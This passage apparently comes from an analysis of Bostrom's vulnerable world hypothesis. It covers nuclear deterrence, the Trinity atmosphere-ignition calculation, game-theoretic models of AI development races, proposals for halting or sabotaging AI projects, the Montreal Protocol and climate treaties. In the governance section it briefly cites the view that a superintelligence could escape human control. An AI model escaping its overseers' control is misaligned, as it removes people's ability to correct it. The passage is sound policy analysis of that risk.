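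Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that deterrence risks the survival of the states it is supposed to protect. He cites war games of a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. War games are poor forecasts, since the players risk nothing and the games start with the war already under way, but they do show how a conflict could escalate even when both sides can still retaliate.

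He argues that states keep relying on deterrence because nuclear weapons have become part of their identity, and disarming would threaten that identity as well as their defence. This may help to explain why some governments are so attached to their arsenals, but the ordinary logic of an arms race is a simpler explanation.

Lewis-Jones also reviews a disagreement about what should replace deterrence. Campbell Craig argues for a world state with a monopoly on all weapons of war, formed by compromise among the great powers. He stresses that they must compromise before a nuclear war. Daniel Deudney proposes deep, verifiable arms control in which states restrain one another without creating a world state. He thinks governments are far more likely to accept mutual reductions than to give a central body decisive military power.

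The failure of the Baruch Plan supports Deudney's view of what states will accept, and later arms control shows that even his more modest proposal is hard to sustain. Craig could answer that agreements between rivals are most likely to collapse when they are most needed, as New START did. But his world state would need the consent of the same governments, and he doesn't convincingly explain why they would trust it with all their weapons when they won't trust each other with inspections.

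Waltz's argument also depends on the possibility of retaliation, which Bostrom's counterfactual rules out. Mueller's argument is less affected, because leaders who don't want a war still wouldn't want one if a first strike were safe. But they might start one anyway out of fear that the other side's leaders were less peaceful.

If deterrence does work today, states could sensibly respond by protecting the conditions that make it work. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defences very limited, so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years without any authority above the two states, until the United States withdrew in 2002. A similar agreement might restrict systems for tracking missile submarines.

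Such an agreement needs much less power than a world ban on nuclear weapons, but each side must be able to check whether the other is complying. Large missile-defence sites are visible from satellites, and a network of sensors across the ocean floor would be difficult to build in secret. Software that found submarines by analysing data from existing satellites would be much easier to hide, so a treaty banning it would do little to reassure a frightened government.

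## Racing to deploy a risky technology: from the first atomic test to superintelligence

Governments can also endanger civilization without attacking anyone, by rushing to use a technology before they know whether it is safe. Bostrom's example comes from the making of the first atomic bomb. He classifies this danger as a Type-2a vulnerability, like the safe first strike, although the disaster would be an accident.

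### Would the bomb set the air on fire?

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss atomic weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, was interested in a more powerful bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release more energy. He asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

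Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, told the journalist John Horgan that the idea "caused great excitement" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to see Arthur Compton, director of the project's Chicago laboratory, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Philip Ball's account in Nautilus dates this visit to July 1943, but Bethe remembered it as 1942, which fits the date that *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) gives for the Berkeley meeting.

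Compton later wrote that it would be better to live as a slave of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But he and Oppenheimer also feared that German scientists were working on a bomb. According to Ball, they decided they had to press on with their own while trying to measure the risk.

Bethe made a first calculation and found the reaction extremely unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin then made a more thorough one. They compared the energy a region of hot air would gain from fusing nitrogen with the energy it would lose as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent to it. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger.

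The loss was always greater, though the margin narrowed as the air got hotter, falling to a factor of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Their 1946 report, whose summary appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was "likely to be started". It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

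The report is dated a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere long before the test. He told Horgan that his only worry that day was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped to design, might not work. Enrico Fermi relieved the tension by jokingly taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

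It is less clear how much risk the project's leaders would have accepted. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton apparently described a limit. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, and Ball as three in a million, about nine times higher. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood and that the chance was zero. Ball doubts that much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

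German leaders had heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction might continue without end, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was not pleased by the thought of ruling a planet that might turn into a glowing star. However, Ball attributes the weakness of the German bomb project to scientists' doubts that they could finish in time to affect the war.

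Germany had fallen far behind the United States in the race to build an atomic bomb. Toby Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Germany started a secret nuclear project in April 1939, only months after the discovery of fission. But it seems never to have considered using fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb fizzles. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its programme as in the first three. Fear of the German programme still shaped American decisions, because a government in a race has to act on what it believes about its rival.

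### Castle Bravissimo

The calculation for Trinity was right, but a later one was badly wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. The other isotope contributed even more, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

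Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation rather than in the one about the atmosphere. He imagines a world, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion would ignite the air and scientists could get this wrong as easily as they did the calculation about lithium.

In this version of the scenario, the scientists carefully calculate a 1 per cent chance that the test will end all life on Earth, and they need ten more years of study to find out whether the test would actually do so. The project's leaders would presumably want everybody to wait. But they would fear that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk, and they might decide that testing the bomb was better than letting Germany have it first.

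A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive in 1945, about 2.3 billion people, means 23 million expected deaths, without counting later generations. Someone who expected a Nazi victory to kill more people than that might think the risk worth taking. But most of the people exposed to it, including everyone in neutral countries, would have had no say in the decision. Bostrom calls this a risk externality.

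Bostrom classifies the case as Type-2a because the rivalry drives the decision, even though the harm is only probable and nobody wants it. The United States and Germany would probably each have waited if they had been sure the other would, so a disaster would have been a failure of coordination and not just bad luck.

He suggests that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could produce the same situation. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

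### A game with two developers

A game with invented numbers shows why both sides might take the risk. Two developers can each launch a new technology now or wait until it is safer. Being first is worth 100, and a tie is worth 50 to each. Each would lose 500 in a disaster. The probability of disaster is 5 per cent if either launches now and 1 per cent if both wait.

If one developer launches and the other waits, the one that launches expects 100 minus 5 per cent of 500, or 75. The table gives one developer's expected result in each case.

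| | If the rival waits | If the rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 75 | 25 |
| Wait | 45 | −25 |

Launching is 30 points better than waiting if the rival waits and 50 points better if the rival launches. Both developers therefore launch and get 25 each, when they could have had 45 each if both had waited.

In the first-strike game with secure retaliation, a government that trusted its rival preferred peace. Here, a developer does better to launch even if it is certain its rival will wait, so reassurance alone won't stop the race. If the risk of launching were above 11 per cent, a developer would prefer to wait if its rival did, and reassurance could work. Even then, a developer that expected its rival to launch would launch too, because the game assumes that one launch creates the whole risk.

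A penalty for launching early can change the result. If it exceeds 50, waiting is better whatever the rival does. A penalty between 30 and 50 makes waiting better only if the developer expects its rival to wait. If the authority catches only half of those who launch early, the first threshold rises from 50 to 100.

The 500 covers only the developer's own loss. Suppose that in a disaster everyone else would also lose a total of 50,000. Launching early raises the probability of disaster by four percentage points, which imposes an expected loss of 2,000 on outsiders, while the developer can gain at most 100. Developers' own interest in avoiding disaster is therefore a poor guide to how careful they should be.

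### More teams, more enmity and more information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first matters. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the probability of disaster is 30 per cent.

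A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins.

The result depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams. Caution benefits a team only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals are added, while cutting corners remains just as useful for getting ahead.
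- If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1). Weaker teams take more risk to make up for their weakness.
- If everybody knows everything, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

In each case the safety level cannot exceed 1. With a maximum capability of 2, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

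| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race much more dangerous, and halving the enmity among five teams removes much of the danger. More surprisingly, the race is usually more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to gamble. When enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, however, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the best of many teams is likely to be strong enough to be more cautious.

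The model simplifies a lot. Real developers can talk to one another, change course partway through and disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Some safety work also makes a product more useful, so it doesn't necessarily slow a team down. The model is best used to understand which conditions make a race worse, and its percentages are not forecasts.

According to Hatz's review, Stafford and colleagues (2022) likewise found in their own model that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. They also found that investment in safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Ord argues from his study of wartime spying that even with security like that at Los Alamos, ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so developers should not leave safety work until just before they succeed.

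### What an authority would have to judge

To stop a race like this, an authority would have to know about a dangerous project before anybody launched it, because the first launch may be the disaster. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large plants. Inspectors of AI projects could look for the many thousands of specialized chips currently needed to train the most advanced systems, but those chips also have many harmless uses.

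The authority would then have to decide whether the project was too risky, which is the hardest part. A ban on nuclear attack needs little judgement, because everyone can agree that destroying a city violates it. But launching a new technology may be sensible at one level of risk and reckless at another, so the authority has to estimate the risk and choose a limit, often when experts disagree and the developer knows more than anyone else.

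Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, has called for AI companies to do calculations like those that preceded the Trinity test. Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a news report that he had done one himself and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. The comparison is useful as a demand for evidence, but Konopinski and his colleagues could use known physics to set an upper limit on how fast nitrogen would release energy. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent machine would behave, so a figure like 90 per cent depends much more on its assumptions.

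Choosing the limit is also difficult. With eight billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everybody means 24,000 expected deaths. An authority might accept that for a technology that would save millions of lives, and refuse it for one that would make phones slightly cheaper. It would also have to consider the harm caused by delay. Refusing every uncertain technology would prevent these disasters, but it would come close to the general halt to technology that Bostrom thinks would itself be an existential catastrophe.

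Secrecy makes errors of judgement harder to catch. The report on igniting the atmosphere remained classified until 1973, so outside scientists could not check it for decades. An authority could publish its reasoning, but that might teach other developers how to build the technology.

Once the authority had judged a project too dangerous, it would need to stop the leader, which might be a superpower or a company that a superpower protects. It would have to act before the launch, since the winner might become too powerful to punish. It would also have to stop everyone behind the leader. Otherwise someone else would win, and the race might become more dangerous, because a new leader with a smaller lead would have less time for precautions.

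To accept a halt, the leading developer would want evidence that its rivals had stopped, and the rivals would want assurance that the halt would not make its lead permanent. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that nobody should expect rivals to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

Inspectors need to know what each developer can do, but the result about information suggests that developers might take more risks if they learned how close their rivals were. A sensible inspectorate would therefore keep the details to itself and tell developers only whether the others were complying. Structured transparency is much easier to apply here than to cameras in every home, because the inspectors would be watching a few dozen developers rather than eight billion people.

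### Treaties, sabotage and looser coordination

The proposals for managing an AI race differ mainly in who would hold these powers. The most ambitious is a treaty. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery to monitor advanced AI development and stop it on demand. They expect this to lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to continue, which might take decades.

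They separate the two because governments that disagree about the danger could still agree that they should be able to stop. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion of building a surveillance system before anybody needs it, but it would threaten ordinary people much less, since it would track large collections of chips. Whoever controlled the switch could still abuse it by stopping rivals' projects and continuing their own, so several countries would have to share control.

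Barnett and Scher compare the risks of their plan with those of three alternatives. In a "US National Project", the American government would race to build advanced AI and then control its development worldwide. Under "Light-Touch", private companies would develop AI with limited regulation, roughly as they do now. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries would slow one another down by threatening to damage each other's projects.

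| Approach | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements and rest on their belief that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control, and that this would probably lead to human extinction. Somebody who thinks this unlikely would see less benefit in a halt and more harm in delaying useful AI. The comparison also favours their own plan, because the low ratings are for a world that already has an Off Switch, which they acknowledge would be difficult to build. A treaty that some countries secretly broke could be much worse.

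In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats between states. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoiled a model's training and, in the extreme case, bomb the project's data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The three authors think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

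If a state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project whether or not it was safe. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. To keep the threat of sabotage stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states tell one another clearly which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency about what happens inside them.

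In the game, sabotage is a penalty for launching. Its advantage is that states can impose it without first establishing a treaty or a world authority. But it works only if rivals can detect a project in time and damage it. Barnett and Scher point out that developers' security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. That range is narrow, and every developer has reason to improve its defences beyond it. Hidden or widely scattered computing would weaken the threat further.

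Sabotage also leaves each government to judge the risk for itself, using intelligence that may be wrong. A state might attack a harmless project, and the victim might treat the bombing of a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so even a much stronger state may decide that stopping a rival is too dangerous. MAIM could plausibly delay a reckless project, which might give governments time to negotiate something better, but it looks fragile as a permanent arrangement.

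Looser forms of coordination would require less of each country. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), one of the proposals Hatz reviews, a group of countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict the supply of chips to countries outside the group. This gives outsiders a reason to join, but it also divides the world into members and non-members, a common complaint about the nuclear order. Countries could also share safety techniques without a treaty. Ding (2024), a study of nuclear safety cooperation that Hatz also summarizes, found that sharing becomes harder as the techniques become more complex, because explaining them may reveal sensitive information and so requires trust.

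Hatz reports that critics object to borrowing any of these ideas from nuclear history because AI is a general-purpose technology, it is harder to detect than a weapons plant, private companies do much of the work, and people disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can still teach useful lessons where the technologies differ. Disagreement about the danger is the most serious objection for a treaty, though, because the superpowers never doubted that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city.

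### Talks and commitments in late 2026

AI companies have become more cautious in some respects, but they have made that caution depend on their competitors. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model predicts this, since a developer with a small lead can take few precautions without falling behind.

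In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a new model after internal safety tests, which shows that companies sometimes hold back on their own.

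Governments have gone less far. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. According to Axios, the next exchange is due by November.

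Outside evaluators could help an authority spot dangerous projects early, and a channel between Washington and Beijing could help each side reassure the other. But as of early October 2026, no international body can order a leading developer to stop. In the game, a promise that can be broken without penalty does not change the payoffs.

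## Worse global warming: changing what millions of people do

In a Type-2b vulnerability, nobody can cause the disaster alone, whereas one careless developer can in a race to launch a risky technology. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which billions of people do ordinary things that slowly make the planet unlivable.

Bostrom cites typical forecasts that the world will warm by 3 to 4.5°C by 2100 if nobody does much to cut emissions. In his counterfactual, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so the same emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming. Fossil fuels are also more plentiful and cheaper to extract, clean energy is more expensive and harder to develop, and nobody can cool the planet artificially. He adds that greenhouse gases might build up for years with little visible harm before temperatures suddenly shoot up.

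Bostrom doubts that civilization could have arisen on such a planet. Cambrian air contained about ten times as much carbon dioxide as today's, which would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life if the climate had been that sensitive. A less far-fetched version involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. They are very powerful greenhouse gases, weight for weight, and hardly exist in nature, so the planet's past is no evidence that releasing them in large amounts would be safe. Bostrom imagines that industry had found far more uses for CFCs and that their effect on the climate was dramatic, delayed and cumulative.

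### Ordinary motives and tiny contributions

In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's annual emissions report. That is about 7 tonnes per person. Someone who stopped emitting entirely would reduce the total by one part in eight billion, which is why Bostrom thinks greater caution by a single actor does basically nothing in a Type-2b case.

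The motives are ordinary too, since the harm comes from incentives that appeal to almost everyone, such as money and convenience. Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive cars or cut down trees did so. By contrast, if individuals could destroy cities, one willing person in a million would be far too many.

In Bostrom's income model, civilization collapses if half the world takes a private action that saves each person a small share of their income. He expects little from altruism alone, but he says a small increase in goodwill could help indirectly, because people who would not give up 1 per cent of their income while their neighbours kept theirs might still vote for a law that applied to everybody.

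### Why partial monitoring is enough

Suppose the action saves a person 1 per cent of a year's income, and the government fines everyone it catches 5 per cent of that income. If the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent, the expected fine is larger than the saving, and a person who compares the two will not take the action. In general, the chance of being caught has to exceed the saving divided by the fine.

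| Gain from the action | Fine of 5% of income | Fine of 20% | Fine of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of income | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% of income | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| 20% of income | No rate is enough | 100% | 40% |

Even fairly lax inspection could deter people from polluting for a 1 per cent gain. Inspectors could check fuel bills a year later, because emissions take time to reach dangerous levels. Some people would ignore the fine, but even if 20 per cent of the world did so, that would be far below the half that causes collapse. Bostrom also concludes that a state can hold polluters accountable after the fact and tolerate a few slipping through. Stopping lone attackers, by contrast, requires near-perfect interception, because a fine after the explosion would come too late.

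The table also shows when this stops being true. If the gain is large, as it might be in a world with very cheap coal and very expensive solar power, the government needs heavier fines or closer inspection. If the action is very hard to observe, the detection rate may be so low that no fine people could afford would deter them. At a detection rate of 0.5 per cent, the fine for a 1 per cent gain would have to exceed twice a person's annual income. Bostrom allows that more intensive surveillance might be necessary in such cases.

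A government can discourage fossil fuel use without monitoring individuals by taxing coal, oil and gas at the mine, refinery or port, so that the price of petrol already includes the tax. A few thousand companies would have to keep accurate accounts, but drivers' movements could stay private.

### Getting states to apply the rule

A state that could enforce any environmental rule perfectly might still choose not to adopt one, which Bostrom considers the main difficulty. Some states will be inclined to leave the costly work to others, and he suggests that an effective global institution could compel them to do their part.

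In the income model, a few holdouts do not matter. If one person in ten broke the rule in states that enforced it, and everyone broke it elsewhere, the share of people breaking it would stay below the halfway mark as long as the enforcing states held at least 56 per cent of the world's people. Preventing a pandemic that one team could start would require every team to comply.

Real warming is harder to stop than warming in the model because halving emissions would only slow it. At current rates, carbon dioxide emissions add about 0.1°C to peak warming every five years, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). At half those rates, the same warming would take ten years. If the climate were five times as sensitive, five years of current emissions would add about 0.5°C. The holdouts would have to cut their emissions eventually, but the others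 would have years to persuade them.

An example with invented numbers shows why they would hold out. Suppose there are 100 equal countries. Each can spend 1 unit on cutting emissions, which prevents 5 units of damage spread evenly among all of them. A country that acts alone spends 1 and avoids 0.05 in damage. If all 100 act, each spends 1 and avoids 5, so everyone is 4 units better off. But each country could save 0.95 by stopping while the others carried on. A penalty above 0.95 would prevent this, as the fine does for individuals, but no government stands above the countries to impose one.

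If each unit of spending prevented 5 units of damage, a country that suffered more than a fifth of the damage would get back more than it spent, and would act alone. If each unit prevented 20, a country that suffered more than a twentieth would do so. Worse global warming might therefore lead more countries to act alone than actual global warming does, provided that governments could see the damage coming. In the delayed version, they might not believe it was coming until most of the gas was already in the air.

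Countries also have to agree on how to share the cost. Giving up 1 per cent of income means $10 a year to someone who lives on $1,000, who probably misses it more than a rich person misses $1,000. Compensating poorer people would be cheap. The poorer half of humanity earns roughly 8 per cent of the world's income, so the richer half could cover the entire loss by giving up about 1.09 per cent of its own income instead of 1 per cent. Negotiations are harder in practice, partly because poorer countries argue that rich ones caused most past emissions and should pay for those too.

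### The Montreal Protocol

The closest real test involved CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut them, and every country has since ratified the treaty. Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the ozone layer is on course to recover.

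The Montreal Protocol put pressure on non-members through trade. Members stopped buying the controlled substances from countries that had not joined. They also had to list products containing the substances and then ban imports of those products from non-members. Duncan Brack explains in his work on the treaty's trade rules that a non-member faced no restrictions if it submitted data showing that it met the limits. He adds that the negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules were mainly meant to get countries to join or to stop factories from moving to countries without limits.

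Trade bans work only if enough countries take part. In the example above, suppose each country's foreign trade is worth 3 units, spread evenly over its partners, and members stop all trade with non-members. When 20 countries have joined, staying out costs 0.6 in lost trade, while joining costs 2.4 in lost trade plus 0.95 for cutting emissions. Nobody else joins, and the members have reason to leave. When 80 have joined, staying out costs 2.4 and joining costs 1.55, including the emissions cuts. Joining becomes the cheaper choice once about 66 countries are members. The Montreal negotiators reduced the risk to early members by having the treaty take effect only after countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Their ban also covered a narrow range of goods, so it cost members little.

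Poorer countries received more time and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund to help them switch. China and India joined only after members had agreed to create the fund. *An International Climate Success Story*, a post by the Climate Leadership Council, an American policy group, credits the use of trade as the "stick", along with aid and technical support that lowered the cost of complying.

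The treaty now also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries agreed to cut their use of HFCs by 80 per cent by 2047, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

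Enforcement is far from perfect. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* describes African campaigners' complaints about illegal and mislabelled refrigerants, and atmospheric measurements of one gas, HFC-23, do not match the emissions that countries report. In 2018 scientists using the same method reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. This is the kind of after-the-fact monitoring Bostrom has in mind, because air samples revealed the violation without anyone watching individual workers, and the delay did limited harm.

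The funding is less secure than the monitoring. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027–2029, allAfrica reports. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million in the previous three-year package. Nearly half of the new amount was carried over from earlier contributions. If the panel is right, some countries will not get the help their promises depended on.

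### What the climate agreements lack

Bostrom contrasts the ozone treaty's success with efforts against global warming, which he says "do not inspire confidence" that the world could handle even harder problems. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and reports on its progress. A country that misses its target or leaves the agreement faces no penalty.

Monitoring is the part that works best. By mid-November 2026, 140 countries had submitted their first progress reports under the current system, and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to a draft decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). But countries' pledges, if all kept, would cut emissions by only 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, and keeping the overshoot beyond 1.5°C as small as still seems possible would take a cut of 45 per cent. Warming by 2100 would be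 2.6°C if countries kept all their pledges, or 2.8°C under current policies.

The United States formally withdrew from the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Its emissions had risen by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress in limiting warming. Other members could criticize the decision, but the agreement gave them no sanctions to impose.

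The UN climate talks also proceed by consensus, so a determined minority can block a decision. The annual conference, COP31, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main political text. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the text because it lacked a clear commitment to move away from fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, blames the EU for threatening to walk out over a text that many developing countries would have accepted. Separate talks on cutting emissions failed after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to an Indian think tank cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). These accounts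 differ over who was unreasonable, but each describes a few governments stopping the rest.

Governments settled 36 other items at the conference, though several of the results were mostly procedural. Contributions to the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with a changing climate, came to about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029. The fund does not pay countries to cut emissions, so it would be a weak incentive to join a treaty even if it met its target.

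Rules copied from the Montreal Protocol would not be enough by themselves. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, substitutes arrived quickly, and the American government judged the benefits of a phase-out to be far larger than the costs. Fossil fuels, by contrast, still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. In 2024, rich countries promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, more than a thousand times what the protocol's Multilateral Fund will have each year.

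### Could a trade club do the work?

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. A trade restriction might do this, but Barrett warned that a powerful one might lack credibility and legitimacy. Members would hurt themselves by using it, so outsiders might doubt that they would use it. He proposed separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases. The Kigali Amendment is close to this proposal. It covers one group of gases, and from 2033 members must stop trading them with countries that have not joined.

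In 2015 another economist, William Nordhaus, proposed a "climate club", whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A uniform tariff is simple and affects every exporter outside the club. A tariff based only on the carbon emitted in making imports would miss most emissions, because people burn most fuel for their own electricity, heating and transport rather than to make exports.

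The European Union has chosen the narrower method. Since January 2026 its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied a carbon cost to imports such as steel, cement and fertilizer, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. This gives other governments an incentive to adopt a carbon price, because they can keep money that Europe would otherwise collect. The deduction resembles Montreal's exemption for non-members that met the limits. But many developing countries object that one rich bloc decided on the mechanism alone, and Chatterjee and Kung list the harm it does to those countries among the matters the Antalya text neglected.

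Whether a club can work without a singleton depends on the same comparison as the fine. A country will join if the trade it would lose by staying out is worth more than the emissions it would have to give up. Most steel exporters could probably meet that condition. But a country that earned 10 per cent of its income from cheap fuel would not abandon it to protect trade worth 5 per cent, and Bostrom deliberately makes fuel cheap and the alternatives expensive in his counterfactual. The G20 accounts for three quarters of world emissions, so a club of about twenty governments could cover most of them. But if the United States or China stayed out, a tariff on its goods would hurt members badly and invite retaliation.

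A club therefore looks adequate when clean substitutes are affordable and the biggest economies want the result, as they did with CFCs. It falls short of what Bostrom means by effective global governance, which has to work even when states have very strong reasons to refuse. Even a successful club would have modest powers. It would check national accounts, measure the air, pay poorer members and set tariffs, without needing to police people's homes.

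### The runaway mob

One of Bostrom's Type-2b cases, "runaway mob", would call for much stronger control. In this case, a mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, and so grows larger and more formidable. More realistically, he suggests that an invention, perhaps a clever incentive system built on cryptocurrency, could make criminal organizations much easier to expand or much more harmful. Many states already struggle to subdue organized crime, and he thinks that only unprecedented powers of surveillance and social control might stabilize such a world.

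The mob's members are ordinary people with an ordinary motive, as in the climate case, but here the motive is survival. No fine outweighs being killed on the spot, so the rule that the detection rate must exceed the gain divided by the fine gives no usable answer. The incentive to join also grows as the mob spreads, because refusing becomes more dangerous, while a driver saves about the same amount on petrol however many others drive.

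A ten-week delay makes almost no difference to a government cutting emissions, but it can make a fast-growing mob much harder to stop. Suppose each member recruits one more person every week. A mob of 100 would include more than half of humanity in 26 weeks. To shrink it, the police would have to remove more than half of its members each week, after that week's recruiting. That means just over 100 people if they start at once, but more than 100,000 a week if they start ten weeks later. In general, if each member recruits *r* others a week, the police must remove more than *r*/(1 + *r*) of the mob each week, which is 90 per cent if each member recruits nine.

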